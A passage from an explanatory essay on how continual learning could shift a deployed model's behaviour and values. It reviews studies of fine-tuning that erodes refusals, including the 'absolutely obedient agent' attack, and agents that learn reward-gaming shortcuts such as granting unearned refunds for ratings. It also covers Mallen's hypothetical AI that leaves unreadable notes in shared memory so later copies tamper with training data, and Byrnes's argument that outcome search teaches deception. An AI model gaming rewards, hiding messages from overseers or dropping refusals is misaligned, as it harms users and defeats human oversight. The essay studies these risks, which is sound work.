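Loss of plasticity thus has opposite effects on the two kinds of distance. The robot's weights kept moving away from their starting point, while the range of useful behaviour it could still learn shrank. Loss of plasticity is a poor safeguard, because the robot ended up walking far worse than it had at its best.

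The remedies remove this limit on learning. One pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which let the ImageNet network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Like the forgetting rate in Titans, it draws the weights towards zero rather than towards the tested model. The remedy that worked best, continual backpropagation, resets the least-used units to random values. In the experiment with 100 classes, it replaced about one unit in the final 512-unit layer every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the outputs until training changes those weights. Dohare and colleagues report that a network treated this way can keep learning apparently indefinitely, in which case it can also keep drifting from the tested model indefinitely.

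Language models seem to be affected more slowly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on repeated cycles of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they taught a copy of the model Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

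Models of 5 and 12 million parameters got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. A model of 83 million parameters began to get worse only after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% before it got worse. Larger models began to get worse later, but the delay grew more slowly than their size. The same decline appeared when the mixture of languages stayed constant, so abrupt changes of task aren't needed to cause it.

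Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues infer that even large language models will eventually lose the ability to adapt efficiently. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they tested is tiny by current standards. If the trend holds, a large model could go through an enormous number of updates before this limit mattered.

### Why reinforcement learning takes shorter steps

Cursor trains Composer on the model's own recent actions, which seems to change a model less than training it to copy answers from elsewhere. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions of the language model with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They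 then tested each version on unrelated benchmarks.

Among models equally skilled at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning had lost a good deal of theirs. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal representations less. On a similarity score where an unchanged model gets 1, measured on random Wikipedia paragraphs, models scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

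Suppose, for example, that a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, and that A and B are both correct. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and strengthens the correct ones. In the simplest case, it eliminates C and leaves A and B in their old proportion, at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is then ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. Supervised fine-tuning on an answer key that lists only B also makes every answer correct, but the model then answers B 100% of the time, and the divergence is ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61.

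Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. They show that, among all the models that score perfectly, reinforcement learning ends at the one with the smallest KL divergence from the model it started from. The proof needs conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a particular model will follow it.

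They also looked for a measure that predicts forgetting. In a small network that sorted digits into odd and even, the KL divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers used a set of correct answers as close as possible to the original model's own. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the new behaviour is from the old, rather than on which algorithm produced it.

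The relationship is looser in language models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on them, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning, reports a correlation of just 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. Some of its models diverged more than others but forgot less.

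These comparisons cover single training runs, so "close to the start" means close to the start of that run. If a later task makes A wrong in the example above, reinforcement learning moves the model from 75% A to 100% B, which is where supervised fine-tuning took it in one step. Reinforcement learning also can't easily bring back C, because it learns only from answers the model still gives.

Luo and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning on a sequence of tasks do forget earlier ones. Their models read both images and text, and the five tasks included medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The researchers argue that earlier studies understated forgetting by using narrow tasks, or datasets so old that the models had probably seen similar material in pre-training. A common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the old model, slowed the learning of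 new tasks without reducing forgetting. The penalty applied only to prompts from the current task, while the damage occurred on prompts from earlier ones.

The two sets of findings are consistent, because shorter steps can still add up. Luo and colleagues propose Continual Policy Optimization, which penalises further movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tried. But during each new task, the method measures movement from the checkpoint at the end of the previous task, so the reference point moves with the model.

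### The pull of pre-training

A language model also seems to have a built-in tendency to return towards the state it was in before its developers taught it how to behave. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, and attribute it to the model seeing vastly more text in pre-training than in the later stage that teaches it to be helpful and safe. According to their theory, a small amount of further training disturbs what the model learned from each dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training dataset were a thousand times larger than the later one, the model would lose what it learned in the later stage about a thousand times as fast as what it learned in pre-training.

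Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models in three equal parts, saving a checkpoint after each. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later checkpoint was trained on the earlier one's answers. The gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to about 30%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier state, which alone may explain the lower loss.

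In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out more positive, but after a little negative training they lost that positivity faster and ended up less positive than the others. The decline was steep at first and then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pre-trained state. They found the same pattern when they used safe and unsafe conversations instead of reviews. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the examples most likely to trigger the reversal are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have said.

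The second round of training deliberately opposed the first, so the experiment shows how easily someone can undo earlier training on purpose. It doesn't show that ordinary experience after deployment would undo it. The theory is also limited, because it describes a model that learns from all its datasets together, whereas a deployed model would learn from them one after another.

If the pull is real, it both limits drift and causes it. Suppose that in the one-dimensional model the pre-trained state lies at −50 and the anchor pulls towards that point instead of zero, again with k = 0.01. At the tested checkpoint, the pull is then 0.5 per update, five times the steady push in the earlier example. The drift is bounded because the model settles around −50, but that is about 50 units from the checkpoint that passed the tests.

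| Influence | Where it pulls the model | Effect on the distance from the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | To its weights after each protected task | Shrinks it for those tasks, if the tested behaviour is among them |
| Replay | To correct answers on the stored examples | Shrinks it for behaviour that the examples cover |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs | To the nearest solution of the current task | Shortens each step without limiting the total |
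| Continual Policy Optimization | To the last task's checkpoint, for selected weights | Slows the drift, but the anchor moves |
| Penalty on large weights | To zero | Limits the size of the weights, but may move them away from the tested model |
| Loss of plasticity | Nowhere in particular | Can enlarge it in weights while narrowing what the model can still learn |
| Continual backpropagation | Nowhere in particular | Enlarges it over time by keeping the network able to learn |
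| Elasticity | To the pre-trained model | Enlarges it at first, then limits it |

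## Do a model's values change as it learns on the job?

Further training can change how a model treats dangerous requests, even when the training data contains nothing dangerous. Researchers have much less evidence that it changes a model's values, which Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* defines as what an agent considers desirable for its own sake. Nobody can reliably identify a model's values from its weights, so experiments measure behaviour instead, such as how often a model refuses to write malware. A model that stops refusing may now give less weight to avoiding harm, or it may have got worse at recognising harmful requests.

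### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that got a 5, the most harmful score.

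After one pass through a collection called Alpaca, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (from 18 replies to 105) and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, another collection, did slightly less damage. Dolly has about 15,000 examples, and Llama-2 trained on them in batches of 128, so one pass took only about 120 updates. Neither collection came from people using the two models.

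Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. More passes through the data did not always make it worse, probably because an overtrained model also gets worse at writing harmful answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training the way it forgets other skills, or that training it to be more helpful may work against training it to be harmless.

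*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* extends the test to newer models and a sequence of tasks: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The models made one pass through each dataset, and training changed only their LoRA adapters. On average across the checkpoints, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 36.7% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B with 44.2%. Before any fine-tuning, the rates were 2.1% and 3.2%, measured in a separate experiment with the same benchmark.

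Some of this decline was intentional, because the researchers put Dolly first to make overcautious models refuse less. The rates also varied widely between stages, and their average doesn't show whether the damage accumulated from task to task, which would matter most for a model that never stops learning.

The researchers also found that how often a model complied with harmful requests depended on which examples it was trained on. They ranked Dolly's examples by the size of the gradient each one produced, then trained copies of the same model on 3,000 examples each, chosen either from different parts of the ranking or at random. Qwen2.5 complied with 18.4% of harmful requests after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection and 5.8% after training on examples near the middle of the ranking.

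Many of the large-gradient examples were short-answer tasks, such as classification. A chat model tends to give long answers, so a one-word target differs greatly from what it would have written and produces a large gradient. A model may therefore lose some of its refusals partly by learning to give short answers. Training on these examples moved the models' outputs closer to those of the pre-trained model, as Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity would predict. But the individual gradients pointed in that direction only slightly more than others did, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Whatever the mechanism, a filter that looks for dangerous content in users' conversations would let such examples through.

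### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training on one narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. As *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes it, fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misaligned in other domains too. Betley's team chose the insecure code deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary use would have the same effect. But a coding assistant that learns from accepted suggestions could encounter similar data, because users may accept insecure code as long as it runs.

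Qi and colleagues had earlier found that just ten training examples could have a broad effect. Some stated that the model was now AOA, an "absolutely obedient agent." Others showed it carrying out harmless requests under that name, such as writing something funny about cats. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Before training, neither Llama-2 nor GPT-3.5 Turbo gave any replies that received the top harmfulness score, even with the same persona in the prompt. After three passes through the examples, which were only three updates because the batch size was ten, Llama-2 gave such replies to 54.2% of the harmful instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 87.3% after ten passes.

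This was a deliberate attack, and the test prompts also addressed the model as AOA. Ordinary users are unlikely to supply such closely matched examples. Still, the model learned a role from harmless requests and then applied it to harmful ones, and a developer who checked each example separately would have found nothing wrong.

### Agents that learn from their own work

Developers have less control over the data when an agent creates its own tasks or learns from its own attempts. Shao and colleagues tested several such agents and call it "misevolution" when self-improvement has unwanted or harmful results.

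One method, Absolute-Zero, has a single model alternate between inventing programming problems and solving them. Shao and colleagues used it to train two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses gradually fell. They also compared several finished models with their starting points, and every model trained on self-generated data had become less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

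One of the two models in the 200-step runs was a base model, which hadn't had the post-training that normally teaches refusals, so its decline is weaker evidence about a finished assistant. SEAgent, which operates a computer, is a closer comparison because it started from a model that had already had post-training. It trains itself on tasks that focus on its recent failures. Before this self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it followed the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

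An agent's behavior can change just as much when its weights are frozen. SE-Agent, a separate coding agent with a similar name, used Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters. It worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time, up from 0.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor completed the attack.

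Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past conversations and the ratings customers gave it. Its conduct was stable for 50 rounds, then worsened sharply by round 60. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Each check used only ten test queries, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the researchers could identify the conversation that caused it. The models that changed their weights declined gradually, with no comparable turning point.

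In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and followed each with a case where the same shortcut would harm someone. In one, a medical agent whose reassurances had earned good feedback told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of them did. The histories were designed to encourage the shortcut, so the result shows that experience can mislead models, but not how often it would in normal work.

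Changing the scaffold can also reduce refusals. An automatic optimiser spent 20 rounds improving a scaffold for programming tasks, and the best version generated three answers and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the three attempts were independent and the scaffold used any available answer instead of a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals, or about 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time. The attempts probably weren't independent, because the researchers set the model's randomness low, but the calculation shows how a search for complete answers can filter out refusals without changing the model. Training that rewards finished work could also change the weights in ways that reduce refusals.

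### What users teach a model

User feedback may reward behavior that the developer doesn't want. For example, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the OpenClaw agent learned to help a simulated student hide the use of AI. But learning from users can also improve a model without obvious damage.

The best evidence for this comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They adapted SDPO, the self-distillation method from the CLaaS experiments, to learn from whatever a user writes next. The model rereads its answer with the user's next message in view, and each token of the answer gets a score:

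Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is a token of the answer, and y₍<ᵢ₎ are the tokens before it. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no," and the model replies "YES, water is wet." If the user's complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 50% to 10%, the comma's score is ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.6, and the update makes the comma less likely. An unrelated next message barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

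The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 exchanges. An earlier project had selected these conversations for signs of feedback, such as corrections and complaints. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers by quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its scores rose from 83.9 to 85.0 for following precise instructions and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a knowledge test.

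The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When the researchers picked conversations at random, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on the assistants' replies from the selected conversations cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of those replies had disappointed users, and some came from older models weaker than Qwen3-4B.

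These results show that a model can learn from real conversations without a general loss of ability, but none of the five measures tests whether it still refuses the requests it refused before. "Alignment" here mostly means giving answers that people prefer and following their instructions. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden reward function of whoever is talking to the model. They warn that users could therefore reward misleading answers or answers that break the developer's rules, and that the method can't by itself distinguish good feedback from hostile feedback.

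The experiment also lacked the feedback loop of real deployment. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies in the conversations, so changes to the model during training never affected how users reacted. The researchers ran a live loop only with simulated users. Judges preferred the updated Qwen3-4B to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. In another run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences over 1,500 exchanges without losing the earlier ones.

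Those preferences were about how answers should be written. It would be less welcome if a model adapted as readily to users who wanted fewer warnings. But feedback can also strengthen a model's restraint. In the CLaaS experiments, it made a model better at keeping its rules under attack.

| Experiment | Did the weights change? | How much learning | Was the data from real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, harmless data | Yes | One pass, or about 120 updates for Llama-2 on Dolly | No, public datasets |
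| *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* | Yes, in adapters | One pass through each of four datasets | No, public datasets |
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Yes | 200 steps in the runs with repeated tests | No, self-generated tasks |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | No | Three rounds of coding tasks or 100 rounds of simulated service | No, benchmarks and simulations |
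| Kleine Buening and colleagues, general training | Yes | About 50,000 exchanges | Yes, but other models wrote the replies |

None of these experiments combines live updates to the weights, real users and repeated tests of refusals. Together they make it very likely that learning on the job could change a model's conduct, but they don't show how much it would change in a well-run product.

### Training data the developer did not choose

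*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways in which learning after release could change a model's goals and values. The first is that the developer loses control over what the model learns from. During post-training, the developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples that reinforce the character it wants, but after release the tasks come from users. The post compares learning after release to a new stage of post-training, in which the model learns to do well at whatever job it has.

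People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. An agent can learn similar habits, even without a hostile user, if its reward favours them. The post also suggests that tasks lasting weeks could put more pressure on an agent to plan its actions around their long-term consequences.

This route has the most experimental support. Experiments show that fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals, and Composer shows that a commercial product can learn unwanted behaviour from real users' reactions. But losing refusals is different from gaining a new aim. Composer avoided edits because avoiding them raised its reward, and nothing Cursor has published suggests that it would have tried to avoid them once the reward changed.

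Quick updates might also help a developer correct the model. If an agent behaved badly in a situation nobody had foreseen, its developer could soon retrain it on that situation instead of adding another instruction to the prompt. But the post notes that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach alignment equally well.

### Reflection that reorganises values

The second route is value systematization, in which, as Ngo describes it, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to care mainly about maximising welfare and see their other intuitions as parts of that aim.

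The process trades off simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values and goals. An AI that has learned in training to form emotional connections with people and to appear trustworthy might combine these into the broader value of gaining influence over people. An AI that values obedience and human morality might instead come to value doing what people would want in an idealised setting. Both changes would simplify the AI's values, but the first would be dangerous and the second might be welcome.

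A model that learns after release could save the conclusions of its reflection and build on them later. The post on safety and alignment lists several possible triggers for such reflection, including conflicts between goals and situations where nobody knows what people would want. Philosophical discoveries could also trigger it. For example, an AI that valued conscious welfare and then came to believe that consciousness does not exist would have to decide what, if anything, to value instead.

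Developers may also encourage a model to reflect on its values. In Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and endorse them. Anthropic appears to believe that values hold up better after such examination. But if the model can remember its conclusions, the developer also has to consider what happens when it disagrees with those values.

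Ngo ties value systematization to an observed tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions. In grokking, for instance, a network suddenly gets much better at handling new examples long after its training error has stopped improving. But Ngo presents the idea only as a sketch, and grokking shows a network finding a simpler way to do a task, which is very different from reorganising its values.

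He also gives reasons to doubt that the process would go very far. AI systems may have less need to simplify than people do, because their networks have more capacity and more data than human brains. And an AI with anything like human conservatism would hesitate to let its values change radically. Learning on the job could even make values narrower. If an AI that wanted resources in general spent all its time on tasks where money was the only resource, training might leave it wanting only money. Ngo calls this value concretization. For a model that spends months doing one kind of work, concretization seems at least as likely as systematization.

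Either change would be hard to detect at first. An agent that had treated honesty as an end in itself might stay honest because honesty helped it gain influence. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning. He doubts that measuring how far the model's weights had moved would reveal such a shift, because most goals might stay the same while their order of importance changed. This route is still conjecture, and neither the experiments on refusals nor those on emergent misalignment test it. Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow lesson can spread, but it doesn't show a model reflecting on values it already had.

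### Spread between copies

The third route depends on many copies of a model sharing memories or updates. Alex Mallen sets out the argument in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, written for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He imagines an AI that, in a few contexts, objects to how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally it leaves a note in a shared memory that people can't read, to make later copies more inclined to act. Over time the concern could become strong and widespread enough for the copies to secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

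Mallen mainly argues that some values spread more easily than others. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to influence later copies, because those with the same values could help it, while a copy that cares only about finishing its present task has no particular reason to do so. The values most likely to spread would therefore include some of the most dangerous.

Suppose one copy in 10,000 has such a value. A test of 1,000 independent conversations with different copies would have about a 90% chance of missing it. If the number of these copies grew by half with each round of updates to the shared memory, about one copy in ten would have the value after 17 rounds. If the number shrank by a tenth each round instead, the value would gradually disappear. Nobody has measured such a rate in a deployed system, so these figures only illustrate how much the outcome depends on it.

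Good evidence supports part of this route. Shao and colleagues showed that memories can change an agent's behavior, and in OpenClaw-RL one shared model learned the preferences of three simulated users. Nobody has clearly shown a model acquiring a value that leads it to spread that value to other copies, and Mallen himself calls the risk speculative.

The closest example is in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, which cites Adele Lopez's reports of chatbot personas that persuade users to revive them in new conversations and to post text online that helps other people revive them too. Shared memories could make this easier by removing the need for people to pass the text along, but they would not by themselves give a model a reason to spread a persona.

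A model may also find it harder to influence later copies deliberately through weights than through notes. Mallen points out that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback isn't an obvious way for a copy to send a message to its successors, because people decide which behaviour to reinforce. In a system like Cursor's, each update also draws on billions of tokens, so one unusual session would normally have little effect, whereas a single memorable note could reach many later copies unchanged. An agent can also copy text more easily than weights. If everything that distinguishes the agent is in a few files, a new copy needs only those files and access to the same model.

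## Can open-ended updating produce minds that one training run could not?

A model that refuses less often, or picks up a habit from its users, is still recognisably the model its developers tested, but years of updates might turn it into a different kind of system. People who study how much artificial minds could differ often begin by picturing every possible mind as a point in a single space.

### The space of possible minds

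The computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The structure of the space of possible minds" in 1984. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that this space includes the biological minds on Earth, those of any extraterrestrials, those that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

Sloman used "mind" broadly. In a passage quoted in Ball's *The Book of Minds* (2022), he proposed describing systems by what they can and can't do, instead of looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected many sharp divisions and many extremes rather than a smooth scale. He also noted that identical computers can behave very differently when they run different programs. In this broad sense of "mind", a language model has a place in the space of possible minds whether or not it is conscious, and two copies of it could move to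 different places as they learned.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, draws a map of possible minds on which all of humanity is a tiny dot, because people share one brain architecture. Two AI designs, he writes, might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Even among only the minds that a trillion bits can specify, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be wrong. A network of 62.5 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up a trillion bits. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. An infinite number requires programs of unlimited length, whereas a network of fixed size has a finite, though enormous, number of possible settings.

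Such counts do not measure probabilities, and nearly all settings of a network's weights would produce gibberish. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) also treats human minds as a small cluster in a much larger space of possible minds, but adds that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goals may still be hard to build.

Yudkowsky's reason for calling people alike also applies to a model that keeps learning. Its later versions share an architecture and a starting point, so they are not random draws from the space of possible minds. But a shared design may constrain them only loosely. One of Yudkowsky's examples was an enzyme that people share with plants and bacteria, and a commenter, Phil Goetz, objected that shared building blocks are little evidence of how similar the finished things are.

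### What more updates make possible

For any one model, the part of the space that matters is its reachable set: all the models that its update procedure could produce from its starting point. If θ₀ is the tested checkpoint, the reachable set after T updates is

R(T) = {θ : some series of T permitted updates turns θ₀ into θ}

Suppose an update can leave the model unchanged, for example because a batch of conversations contains nothing to learn. Then the model can become anything in T + 1 updates that it could become in T, because the last update can change nothing. R(T) is therefore contained in R(T + 1), so the reachable set can't shrink as T grows.

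If a model has a single weight that starts at zero and can go up by 1, go down by 1 or stay the same at each update, the weight has 3 possible values after one update and 21 after ten. If the weight had to change every time, it could be 1 after one update but not after two, so the set of possible values would lose some members while gaining others.

If the updates are bounded, the limit on drift caps the number of possible versions, however many updates are made. With a limit of 5, the one-weight model has 11 possible values after five updates, and further updates add none. A real network could have far more versions within its limit. Even if each of 8 billion weights could take only two neighbouring values, there would be two to the power of 8 billion versions, though most would probably behave much alike.

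The architecture also sets an outer limit. As long as the number and arrangement of the weights stay the same, any series of updates can only produce one of the possible settings of those weights.

Nobody can list every member of a real model's reachable set. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* cites a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) to let a learning system learn in test environments and chart the behaviours it might develop. This would sample the reachable set and could easily miss rare members.

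### Possible, likely and untested

A larger reachable set makes more minds possible. It takes separate evidence to show whether unusual minds become likely and whether anyone tests them before people use them.

The range of models that updating could produce can grow much faster than the range it is likely to produce. Suppose each update is equally likely to raise the one-weight model's weight by 1, lower it by 1 or leave it unchanged. After 100 updates the weight has 201 possible values, but about 95% of the time it ends within 16 of where it started. The chance that it reaches 100 is about 2 in 10⁴⁸. However long such a model keeps learning, it may still not have visited most of its possible values. Distant models become likely only if something keeps pushing the updates in one direction, as in the earlier drift model.

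Whether an updated model gets tested depends more on the developer's routine than on how much the model has changed. Each new version of Composer has to pass tests, even though five hours of updates are unlikely to produce anything exotic. With CLaaS, even a small change for the worse could reach users untested. The worrying case is a steady push in a direction that nobody is checking, and a wide range of possible models is, on its own, weak evidence of such a push.

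### Could one long training run have done the same?

A sceptic can say that a stream of updates is just a long training run that happens to continue after release. Let U be the update rule and xₜ the data for update t. The final model is then

θ_T = U(… U(U(θ₀, x₁), x₂) …, x_T)

A developer with the same data in the same order, and the same random numbers, could run these updates in a laboratory and get the same weights, apart from small rounding differences. The sceptic is therefore right that, with a fixed architecture and update rule, a sufficiently long training run can reach any model that open-ended updating can.

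Real training runs differ from that imagined one, starting with the order of the data. Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that machine learning usually works with shuffled data from a source that doesn't change. A deployed model gets its data in the order events happen. Suppose a model has one weight, which moves 10% of the way towards each example, and it sees a hundred examples with the value 0 followed by a hundred with the value 1. The weight ends almost exactly at 1. If the developer shuffles the same 200 examples, the weight typically ends near 0.5. According to Transformer, developers usually update a language model by retraining it on the old material together with the new.

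The training data also has to exist, so a developer can't train in advance on users' reactions to answers the model hasn't given yet, or on mathematics nobody has discovered. Simulated users and laboratories can supply substitutes, but the developer then chooses what goes into the simulation.

*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a post on a personal blog, contrasts continual learning with a monthly routine in which a company such as Anthropic would collect successful coding sessions and train its next model on them. This routine also uses experience from deployment, but the company chooses the sessions and can examine a finished model each month. Open-ended updating can lack both steps. The important differences from an ordinary training run are therefore who chooses the data and whether anybody examines the result, and a developer could keep either step in a system that continued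 to learn.

### Byrnes's sealed box

Steven Byrnes (2026) makes the stronger argument that learning without end would change what kind of agent a model is. In a dialogue in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world inside. He then asks whether the models could, over the equivalent of thousands of years, make the kind of progress that people made between 30,000 BC and today, inventing new fields and then building further fields on top of them.

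Byrnes thinks open-ended updating could not take today's language models beyond what one training run can produce. To get there, he argues, a model would have to change its weights, because notes in a context window wouldn't be enough. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he supports this with another thought experiment. A developer removes every trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) from a model's training data, then puts textbooks on the subject into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not go beyond the books and solve hard new problems.

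His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A student has to understand matrix multiplication before she can understand eigenvectors, and her brain changes the whole time she is learning. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information can't go from a later layer back to an earlier one. The model can therefore build only so many new concepts on top of each other. It starts the next token with the same weights, so the textbooks are as unfamiliar as before.

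A commenter replied that the model could write down what it had worked out and read it back. Each written token takes a result from the last layer back to the first, which removes the fixed limit on the number of steps. Reinforcement learning might teach the model to write explanations that suited its early layers. Byrnes answered that a good textbook already contains good explanations, and the model's notes would be more text it couldn't understand.

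Byrnes says that nobody has done this experiment, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about how much a model can absorb in one pass. The commenter agreed that models at the time would fail, but he thought that AI could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, since models already know the relevant fields. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* similarly suggests that an AI could do an ordinary office job without open-ended learning. Byrnes's argument matters most for long scientific projects. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives mathematics and cancer research as examples of work that might need unbounded changes to the weights.

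### Why the updates would need an objective

If the models in the box do change their weights, something has to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that a rule such as "keep whatever seems right" would let errors accumulate. Suppose each new idea is sound 99% of the time and depends on all the ideas before it. A chain of 100 ideas is then entirely sound 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 less than 1% of the time. If a check catches nine errors in ten, about 99.9% of the remaining ideas are sound, and the chance that a chain of 500 is entirely sound rises to 61%.

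Byrnes thinks the check has to depend on results, which makes it an objective. He thinks an AI can achieve difficult things only by imitating people, as language models learn to do in pre-training, or by searching for actions that bring about a desired outcome, which he calls consequentialism. The models in the box have nobody to imitate, because nobody has invented the new fields yet, so they have to search for outcomes. By default, that search uses any means that work, so "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Over the centuries in the box, more and more of what the models learn comes from the objective, and they gradually lose the decent behaviour they learned from human writing.

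Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI than language models, one closer to the brain and based on reinforcement learning and planning. His argument applies to language models only if somebody finds a way to make them learn without limit.

He argues convincingly that open-ended learning needs some check on its errors, but the step from there to ruthlessness is weaker. A proof checker is a check, and a model that learned only which proofs are valid would be under no pressure to deceive anyone. That pressure would come from objectives that involve dealing with people, such as making a company profitable. A box that produced a whole civilisation's worth of technology would probably need some objectives of that kind, but a model that spent ten years on number theory might not.

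A commenter also argued that imitation and consequentialism aren't the only options, because people constantly learn in a third way, from observations that surprise them. Byrnes replied that an agent can correct its beliefs about the world from surprises, but can't learn from them what to do in a field where nobody has acted before. That is a reasonable answer about choosing actions, though much of science consists of correcting beliefs.

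### How fast new data could outweigh the old

The dilution would take years at the speed of today's fastest product. Suppose developers trained a model on 30 trillion tokens, and that it then learns from 10 billion more every five hours. Both figures are assumptions, though the second is roughly in line with Composer's training cycle. A year contains 1,752 five-hour periods, which adds 17.52 trillion tokens. After t years, the new data's share of everything the model has trained on is

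s(t) = 17.52t / (30 + 17.52t)

| Time since release | New tokens (trillions) | Share of all training tokens |
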